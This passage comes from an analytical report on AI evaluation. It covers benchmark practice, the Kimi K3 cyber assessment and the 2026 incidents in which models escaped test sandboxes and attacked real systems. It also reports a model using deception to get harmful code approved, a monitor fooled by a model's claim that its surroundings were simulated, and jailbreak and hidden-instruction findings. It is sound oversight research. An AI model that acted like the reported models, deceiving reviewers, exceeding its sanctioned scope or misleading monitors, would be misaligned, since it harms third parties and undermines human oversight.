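Evaluators should decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor likely to be in the model's training data. They should test an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. They should start with small trial runs and keep full logs, the model version, the name of the company hosting it and the exact code. They should also read transcripts, especially those of failed attempts. These steps would have given evaluators a good chance of catching Singapore's parsing fault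 or the wrong file name.

The network gives more exact advice on elicitation. Evaluators should divide a benchmark into three separate parts. They explore the model's behaviour on two to five questions, improve their prompts on roughly 70% to 80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. Without separate questions for the final score, evaluators may tune a prompt to particular questions and overstate what the model can do on others. With a 100-question benchmark, only 20 to 30 questions are left for the final score, so each is worth three to five percentage points.

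The guidance says evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring rules and graders, but may adapt prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do. This makes sense within one study, but institutes that all adopted the same grader would share its errors. The human check is the main protection against this, so a small institute that skipped it to save money would lose more protection than it might realise.

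The guidance omits most of the tests that matter for dangerous frontier models. It does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, models' tendencies, or studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. It also does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results, so two institutes could follow it fully and still disagree about whether a score of 60% is dangerous.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members had already agreed on broader principles, such as stating the uncertainty of results and reporting each evaluation separately. They had not agreed on whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, or on how flexible a common report template should be. It is also unsettled whether cheaper versions of tests are good practice.

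UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists papers in which network members answered some of the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help attackers or end up in training data. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask which decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests that show where deeper work is worthwhile. The network plans to focus on AI agents next.

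### The assessment of Kimi K3

The joint test of Kimi K3 was different, because CAISI and UK AISI wanted to know what a powerful new model could do. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made the model available online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes had a week to test it before they published their joint assessment on 23 July, and they called the results preliminary.

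One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable of hacking. Kimi K3 did not reach the highest level, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, on any of the tasks. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

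The other published test was The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The two best models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* fairly concluded that the run did not show how reliably the model could attack real companies. But the run did show that open-weight models could now complete an attack of this kind, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have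 downloaded it.

CAISI also gave Kimi K3 an overall score for hacking ability, with a wide margin of error. The score came only from ExploitBench because the model's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run. Other models' scores drew on more tasks in more areas. All 41 ExploitBench tasks involve one piece of software, so a model that is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers would get a misleading overall score, even with two institutes behind it.

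The institutes also tested the American models with some safeguards off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This allows a fair comparison of capabilities, but it understates how much easier Kimi K3 would be to misuse, because the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on.

### Separate tests of Kimi K3

Irregular ran its own tests on its own copy of Kimi K3. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model again did better than GLM-5.2 and worse than the strongest closed models. It was the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, which simulates attacks with several stages, but it solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real software.

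This agreement is good evidence for the ranking. Irregular used different tasks and hosted the model itself, so a fault in ExploitBench or in the institutes' access would not have affected its results. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis and can both be true. CAISI stressed that Kimi K3 was significantly below the leading models, while Irregular thought the gap might be shrinking on some long tasks, since closed models had first solved CyScenarioBench only in early 2026.

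The model ranked closer to the top on general tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, placed it behind only Claude Fable 5 on long office-style tasks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reported that the model trailed both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. These results are consistent with the hacking tests, because a model can write excellent reports and still be mediocre at attacking browsers. This is why a government should not use one overall ranking to judge a particular danger.

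Neither the joint assessment nor Irregular's describes training Kimi K3 further for hacking, which anyone with enough computing power can do once the weights are public. If such training would help the model a great deal, both assessments may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do with it.

The testing of Kimi K3 is the closest so far to a comparison of joint and separate testing, but it can't show which works better. Irregular and the two institutes used different tasks, and nobody knows the model's true abilities well enough to say whose results were more accurate. The network's exercises showed that institutes can align their methods and find faults in their setups. They don't show which approach works better either, because no separate team tested the same models with the same resources. If CAISI and UK AISI had each recorded its own conclusions about Kimi K3 before combining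 them, readers could have seen what one institute caught and the other missed.

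## Failures that spread through a shared tester or a single gatekeeper

A common-cause failure happens when one fault makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. For example, two working smoke alarms wired to the same fuse will both go silent if it blows. If two evaluators each overlook a danger because it is hard to find, by contrast, they have made two separate mistakes, and either could do better with a different method. A common-cause failure has a single source, which may lie outside the evaluators. In 2026 one such source was a testing company's network, and another was a government's decision about who could see new models.

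### One test environment for several developers

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, a commercial security company.

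In each case the model's task was to break into a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment had a live connection, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's models, did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Either could have tested the connection beforehand or read the logs more closely. Making two organisations responsible for a check doesn't help much if each leaves it to the other, as perhaps happened here.

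OpenAI had the same problem with the same tester. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had notified it on 29 July of a model that broke into a real website during a supposedly offline test. The website happened to share a name with the fictional target, and one of Anthropic's incidents began the same way. Irregular normally checks that its invented companies don't share names with real ones. It blamed "human oversight" for the lapse, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. If Irregular used the same exercise for both clients, one carelessly chosen name contributed to incidents at both.

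Meta was apparently the third developer, though there is less public evidence of its involvement. Reuters relayed a report on 5 August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the summer as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". OpenAI also wrote that Irregular had told it of related incidents at other labs in the same environment. These reports are consistent with Meta being the third developer, but CyberScoop's account of Irregular's post-mortem covers only Anthropic and OpenAI.

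The fault was also older than it first seemed. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found some that its search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. It dated from January 2026, so open connections of this kind had gone unnoticed for about six months. In a later assessment, Anthropic confirmed that the same partner had built all the tests involved.

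Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no other case as serious. This is reassuring, but it relies on Claude to judge Claude's behavior. When Anthropic tested a new automated monitor on one of the incidents, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

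Suppose each testing company has a 2% chance per year of a serious containment fault, one that lets a model reach systems outside the test, and that such a fault affects all the company's clients.

| | Three developers, three testers | Three developers, one tester |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer affected | 5.9% | 2% |
| All three affected | 0.0008% | 2% |
| Average number of developers affected | 0.06 | 0.06 |

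Sharing a tester does not increase the average number of developers affected by testing failures, but it means they are affected at the same time. A tester with a serious fault has to stop work. When Irregular paused the evaluations in question, every client that depended on them lost them at once. But news of the fault also spread quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about it on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

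### The incident at UK AISI

More testers would not have prevented every incident that summer, because UK AISI had one of its own in the same weeks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range (a simulated network for hacking tests) with a new one. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, a model used deception to try to get harmful code approved for a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

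The cause was different from Irregular's. UK AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, so the models could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved. It had told the models which networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules.

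UK AISI caught the problem much sooner than Irregular and its clients did. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the 28th, and they stopped the runs within about an hour. But they found the transfers through general security monitoring. UK AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, and has since begun to introduce one.

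Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none. These figures don't give a clean comparison because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used something left online by another company's model, almost certainly Mythos 5. If an evaluator tests two developers' models at the same time with an open internet connection, one model's results may therefore depend on what the other did.

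Mythos 5 was also responsible for one of the incidents at Irregular, so both evaluators had trouble with the same model, which neither had supplied. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. It later changed its mind. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model carried on much as before unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited its task.

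UK AISI's incident supports this conclusion because the model there had a real, permitted internet connection and had not been told it was offline, so a false belief taken from its instructions can't explain what it did. If Irregular had been the only tester, it would still be easy to blame the misconfiguration. The support is limited because UK AISI could not establish when the model understood that its actions were real, and Anthropic reached its new view mainly through its own experiments.

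### Finding dangers and containing models

The incidents at Irregular are a reason not to rely on one tester, while the incident at UK AISI is a reason not to have many. Both lessons are right because finding dangers and containing models are different tasks. Each additional evaluator makes it less likely that a danger goes unnoticed, since only one evaluator has to find it, but more likely that a model escapes, since every evaluator has to keep its models contained.

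Whether a new evaluator is worth this risk depends on what it adds. In the earlier example, where each evaluator misses 20% of dangers, adding a second one with a different method cuts the share that both miss to 1.75%. If each evaluator has a 2% chance of a containment fault, the chance of at least one fault rises from 2% to 4%, which seems worthwhile. Adding a third evaluator that uses the same method as the first two cuts the share of missed dangers only from 13% to about 10%, while the chance of a fault rises from 4% to 5.9%. The 2% is an assumption, and events in the summer of 2026 suggest it may be too low for hacking tests.

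Separate evaluators provide less spare capacity when several have to stop testing at nearly the same time, which can happen even when the faults have different causes. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. UK AISI stopped its related tests on 28 July and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Irregular had paused its tests by early August. Anthropic had looked for incidents after OpenAI's disclosure and then told Irregular what it found, while UK AISI's own security monitoring detected a separate problem.

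Evaluators can reduce the containment risk by simulating more of the test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used language models to simulate the whole outside world, so GPT-6 Astra could not affect anything real. The model still attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. With tests like these, adding another evaluator adds little risk.

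The drawback is that a model may behave differently if it can tell that its surroundings are simulated. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic therefore could not tell how they would behave on the real internet. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers have it. It is probably sensible to allow live connections only for the few tests that need them, and UK AISI now requires its staff to justify each connection.

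Evaluators can share containment rules more safely than tasks or graders, because two institutes' findings don't become more alike when both check their connections before a test and watch the logs during it. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without safeguards. But shared rules can also have gaps, and someone outside has to look for them. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts for an initial eight weeks, and UK AISI plans to have METR review its own. METR will then be able to compare the two cases closely, though anything it overlooks in both will probably stay hidden.

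### The setup error in the Zero Energy test

A fault in one evaluator's setup can also distort its findings without harming anyone. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong defences and no route deliberately left open for an attacker. UK AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off.

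GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

But a configuration mistake gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than UK AISI had intended. Although they had no login details, they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. UK AISI disclosed this along with the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a detailed account of the test, does not explain how the institute discovered the mistake.

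The institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. But a finished system can differ from its design, just as Irregular's connection stayed open even though Anthropic had planned an offline test. Reviewers would have had to examine the running network to find either mistake.

Repeating the test could not have corrected the error either. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this setup is probably at least 74%. But every run began with the same head start, so the runs reveal nothing about how often the model would get inside in the first place. Its chance of success from outside is:

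chance of getting a foothold × chance of taking over the network from there

If the model got a foothold only 30% of the time but always succeeded once inside, its overall success rate would be 30%. That would be far below 100%, but still alarming because attackers can try many companies.

Despite the error, the test shows that the models can find their own way through a well-defended network from a limited starting point. That is a large advance on April, when a model first completed The Last Ones. Because of the error, the test does not show that they can break into such a network from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and failed, so the extra access did not make the task easy. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

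UK AISI also said that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, the company's highest level of hacking ability. One criterion for that rating is that a model can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a general goal. An attack that starts inside the network is weaker evidence of this. OpenAI published its rating two weeks before UK AISI's report, but four days after UK AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The rating therefore did not depend on the report, but OpenAI may already have known the test results, so the two judgements may not be fully independent.

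A second evaluator with its own network would be the best check, because it would be unlikely to repeat the same configuration mistake.

### The American request to withhold models

A second evaluator can't check anything without access to the model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

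The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. A senior official also told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The security argument could justify delaying foreign access to a model that is unusually good at hacking, but the argument based on the developers' nationality would apply even to a harmless model.

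The security argument has some force. A model that can break into networks is dangerous if handled carelessly, and Mythos 5 had acted against real targets while UK AISI was testing it. According to Reuters, in the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the request came as the White House was weighing the risks of such models after a series of incidents. But Mythos 5 had done much the same in Anthropic's own tests with Irregular, so the incidents justify demanding better containment from everyone rather than singling out the British.

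Anthropic made its new model Mythos 5.1 available only to a group of American organisations, not to UK AISI, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three further models that the companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 at all. It could still test a public model after launch, but without special access the safeguards would be on, and its findings would come too late to affect the release.

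UK AISI kept some access, and on 28 September it published the simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release. The request was also for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a delay can use up most of the time available. If a developer plans to release a model 35 days after finishing it, and the US government takes the full 30 days that its voluntary framework allows, UK AISI would have five days left. That is enough to run a test it has already built, since it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, but not to follow up a surprising result.

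On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The administration and the two companies did not immediately comment. UK AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release, which is consistent with the report. But the Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether Anthropic has started sharing its models again.

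Governments can also restrict what an evaluator publishes. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on American models, and the reports appear to have stopped. So in September, CAISI could test new models first but apparently couldn't publish its findings. The British institute was free to publish, but had to wait for access. The public may have had no government findings on a model like Mythos 5.1, even though two governments had institutes able to produce them.

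### Which evaluators could carry on

We can test how much protection several evaluators give by removing one body at a time and asking who could still test an unreleased American model. The last column of the table is partly a judgement, because evaluators do not publish all their arrangements.

| What goes wrong | Who is affected | Who could probably still test |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's environment has a fault | Anthropic, OpenAI and apparently Meta | CAISI, UK AISI and METR |
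| UK AISI's environment has a fault | Developers and governments that use its findings | CAISI, Irregular and METR |
| Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, has a bug | Every evaluator that uses it | Evaluators with other software |
| A developer refuses access | Every evaluator without legal powers | The EU AI Office, if the developer offers the model in the EU |
| The US government objects to sharing abroad | UK AISI and perhaps private testers abroad | CAISI and American testers |

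Having several evaluators protects against a fault or political decision at one body only if the others don't depend on that body for access. It protects much better against technical faults than against refusals to grant access. If Irregular's network fails, UK AISI can use its own. But UK AISI's staff, budget and cyber ranges didn't help it get access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic controlled the model and the US government could influence Anthropic. Open-weight models have no such gatekeeper. Irregular could test its own copy of Kimi K3, and no government could have stopped other evaluators from doing the same once the weights were public.

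## Turning several evaluators' findings into one verdict

Evaluators who test the same model may disagree about it. Someone then has to turn their findings into a decision to release the model or hold it back. The rule for doing this can matter more than the number of evaluators, because under a bad rule three evaluators let more dangerous models through than one would.

### Any alarm, a majority or one clearance

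Suppose three evaluators test a model. Each has a 20% chance of missing a danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator decides | 20% | 10% |
| Any alarm stops the release | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| The majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| One clearance is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% |

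If any alarm stops the release, a dangerous model gets out only when all three evaluators miss the danger, which is the 0.8% chance calculated earlier. But a safe model gets out only when none of them raises a false alarm (0.9³, or 72.9%). If the majority decides, the verdict is wrong only when at least two evaluators make the same mistake. If one clearance is enough for release, the evaluators stop a dangerous model only when all three find the danger (0.8³, or 51.2%).

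The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Suppose 10 models in 100 are dangerous. Holding back a model whenever any evaluator raises an alarm would stop about one more dangerous model than a majority vote would, but also about 22 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 23 times as bad as holding back a safe one, which is clearly true for a model that could help someone start an epidemic but may not be for one that sometimes gives poor financial advice.

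In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied the same trade-off in companies by comparing two ways of choosing projects. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if two bureaus both accept it. In a "polyarchy", it goes ahead if either of two firms accepts it. If each accepts a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is never negative, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

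Several separate evaluators form a hierarchy in this sense if each can stop a release, even though none ranks above the others. They form a polyarchy only if clearance from any one of them is enough for release.

The hierarchy does better when

(1 − α) × z₂ × p₂(1 − p₂) > α × z₁ × p₁(1 − p₁)

Here α is the share of good projects, z₁ is the gain from a good one, z₂ is the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a single screener accepts a good project and a bad one. With two of the evaluators above, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.2. If 90% of models are safe, requiring both clearances is better when a dangerous release does more than about five times as much harm as a safe release does good.

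Sah and Stiglitz also pointed out that the way an organisation arranges its decisions affects both which errors people make and how those errors add up. An evaluator that can stop a release on its own will probably want stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. This caution need not be a bad thing. Suppose it cut each of the three evaluators' false alarms to 3.5% but raised their individual misses to 38%. If any alarm still stopped the release, the three would together miss 5.5% of dangers and stop about 10% of safe models. They would stop as many safe models as a single evaluator with the original standard, but miss about a quarter as many dangers.

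Between the two extremes, a committee can require any number of its members to agree. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how many members should have to agree and how large the committee should be, given the cost of each extra evaluation.

The classic argument for majority voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If evaluators each miss 20% of dangers independently, a majority vote among three misses 10.4%, among five 5.8%, and among eleven 1.2%.

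Majority voting can fail badly when evaluators' errors aren't independent. In the earlier example, in which every evaluator has an 80% chance of missing each of the hardest fifth of dangers, a majority of three misses 18.5% of all dangers, hardly better than one evaluator. A majority of eleven does slightly worse, missing 19.8%, because each evaluator will probably miss a hard danger, and adding voters makes it more likely that most of them do. All eleven would miss only 1.7% of dangers, so when the majority misses a danger, at least one evaluator has usually found it and been outvoted.

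Evaluators' findings shouldn't really count as votes, because they often come with evidence. If one institute has a method that gets past a model's safeguards, the others can try it, even if they failed to find it themselves. A government could therefore run a check whenever any evaluator raises an alarm, instead of stopping the release at once. Suppose the check confirms 10% of false alarms and dismisses 5% of real dangers. The three evaluators and the check would then let through 5.8% of dangerous models and stop 2.7% of safe ones. A majority vote stops about as many safe models but lets through nearly twice as many dangerous ones.

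The check works less well when the evidence is hard to share. An evaluator may suspect that a model is hiding an ability without being able to show it, or may hold classified evidence that the others can't see. Whoever decides would then have to judge how far to trust that evaluator.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

If a developer can choose its evaluator, the weakest of these rules can apply in practice even if no one adopts it. In Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects goes to the other. A developer could likewise take a dangerous model from one evaluator to the next until one cleared it. With ten evaluators like those above, it would get a clearance 89% of the time, even if every evaluator was honest.

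Competition could make this worse, because an evaluator that often raises alarms may lose clients to one that seldom does. This is a serious objection to having many evaluators, since a developer that fails a single joint assessment can't switch to another evaluator.

No law in the United States requires a developer to get clearance from a private evaluator of its choice before releasing a model, so the problem would probably be milder for now. A developer could invite evaluators it expects to be lenient and quote their reports. The problem would be more serious if clearance became a condition of sale, as in the later stage of Hassabis's plan.

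The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant itself hires and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them over two years:

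- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Other plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, which was probably less than an honest audit cost.
- Engineering colleges measured 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

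Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates (fine solids in smoke), the auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

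Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance. In terms of this report's example, auditors missed roughly two-thirds of violations under the old system and about one in seven under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they had been assigned to, so the improvement came mostly from the rules rather than from better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

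The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Assigning auditors without checking them might have achieved much less.

The trial shows that much of the objection about lenient evaluators can be met without merging them. The 42 audit firms working in its first year remained separate businesses. The trial changed who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone repeated their measurements. The repeat measurements were a second evaluation by another body, which a single joint assessment would not have had.

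The effect would probably be smaller for AI. The Gujarat auditors could have measured the pollution correctly and often didn't bother, whereas an AI evaluator may work hard and still miss a danger because it lacks the skill to find it, which better incentives can't fix. Measuring smoke a second time also gives a fairly clear answer, but if a second AI evaluator finds nothing, that doesn't show the first was right. And the plants had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator sometimes cut off offenders' water or electricity, while most AI evaluators have no such power behind them.

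### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two evaluators who keep separate lists can also estimate how many flaws they both missed. Suppose evaluator A finds 12 flaws in a model's safeguards, evaluator B finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12 flaws, so B seems to find about half of the flaws. If B's 10 flaws are about half of the total, there are about 20. The two have found 16 between them (12 + 10 − 6), so they both missed about 4.

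This is capture-recapture, the ecologists' method mentioned earlier. In general:

estimated total = flaws A found × flaws B found / flaws both found

Software engineers use the same formula, as in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, to estimate how many defects remain after two people inspect a program or document. El Emam and Laitenberger explain that a team can then decide whether another inspection is worthwhile. AI evaluators could similarly use the formula to decide whether a model needs another week of testing.

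A joint team that reports a single list of 16 flaws can't make this estimate, because its list would look the same whether 4 or 40 flaws remained. The team could split in two and have each half keep its own list, but then the halves would be testing separately at least part of the time.

As in the earlier example with 100 dangers, the estimate is usually too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose the model actually has 30 flaws, 10 easy and 20 hard. A finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, while B finds 70% and 15%:

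| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Found by A | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Found by B | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Found by both, on average | 5.6 | 0.6 | 6.2 |

The evaluators would again report 12 and 10 flaws, with about 6 in common, and conclude that 4 remained unfound. The actual number would be 14. Most of the overlap comes from the easy flaws, so each evaluator seems better at finding flaws in general than it is.

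Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that capture-recapture also underestimates the remaining faults in real inspections, because software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions. In their experiment, a correction based on past experience improved the estimate. AI evaluators have little comparable experience because they seldom learn how many flaws a model really had.

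The estimate can also be too high. This happens if A is good at finding the flaws that B misses, because they will then have few findings in common. It also happens if the developer repairs the flaws A found before B starts, because B can no longer find them. If A tests biology while B tests hacking, they will have no flaws in common and the formula gives no answer. When the numbers are small, a difference of a few shared flaws also changes the estimate a lot. If A and B had shared 4 flaws instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 30, and with 8 it would have been 15.

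Comparing two evaluators' findings is most useful as a warning that flaws remain. If they tested the same thing and found mostly different flaws, they have probably missed many more. If they found mostly the same flaws, they may have found nearly all of them, or both may be good at finding only the easy ones.

### The outside tests of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. Several outside teams tested its safeguards and security. The table combines counts from two OpenAI publications, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and a September post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

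| Team | Subject | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety | Biological safeguards | 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | Biological safeguards | 3 partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | Biological safeguards | 7 universal attacks |
| CAISI | Security of the product | 2 vulnerabilities |
| Several cybersecurity organisations | Instructions hidden in web pages | No count published |

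A universal attack is a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI also wrote that UK AISI had sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports, but those covered GPT-5 as well.

Neither document gives the number of flaws that any two teams both found, so outsiders can't estimate how many all the teams missed. The counts also measure different things. A submission could contain several conversations, and OpenAI judged on review that some of the 16 serious submissions contained only permitted material. A partial vulnerability got past some layers of defence but not all of them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) asks when the success rates of such attacks can count as measurements of a system's safety. The same question applies to these totals, so UK AISI's seven attacks and FAR.AI's three don't show that UK AISI was more than twice as good.

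The teams also worked under different conditions. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks. UK AISI started in May, at first on an older model and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds, it attacked and OpenAI made repairs. UK AISI could also read the private reasoning of the systems that monitored the model, which no ordinary attacker can do. FAR.AI could not have found any flaw that OpenAI had repaired before FAR.AI started testing.

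With numbers this small, even a published overlap would have given only a rough estimate. The formula would give a total of 21 flaws if FAR.AI and UK AISI had found one in common, but 10 or 11 if they had found two. OpenAI had a better opportunity to estimate the total by comparing the 16 experts' findings with one another, because there were more experts, they all worked on the same safeguards, and they made many more submissions.

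OpenAI withheld details of the hidden-instruction attacks to avoid giving attackers a roadmap, which is sensible. But publishing the number of flaws that two teams both found would not help attackers much, because it reveals no method. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that a number of other published exercises also did not fully report their findings or costs.

The tests do show the value of covering different subjects. The two vulnerabilities CAISI found could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and a team of biologists would have been very unlikely to find them. CAISI at first thought that security measures made both flaws useless. After further analysis, it found a way to combine them with another kind of attack. The combination worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI had sent its first impression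 to a committee, the committee might well have dismissed a real danger. This is a reason to consider the chance that a second team checking an alarm will wrongly dismiss it.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that American and British testers also found several ways to attack Anthropic's Claude through hidden instructions, as well as a universal attack serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards. The article does not specify which institute found each attack, so these findings can't be used to estimate what both missed, either.

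### Seeing each other's results too early

Separate evaluators lose much of their value if they learn each other's results before they have finished. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If the second stops looking half the time when the first reports finding nothing, that chance rises to 12%.

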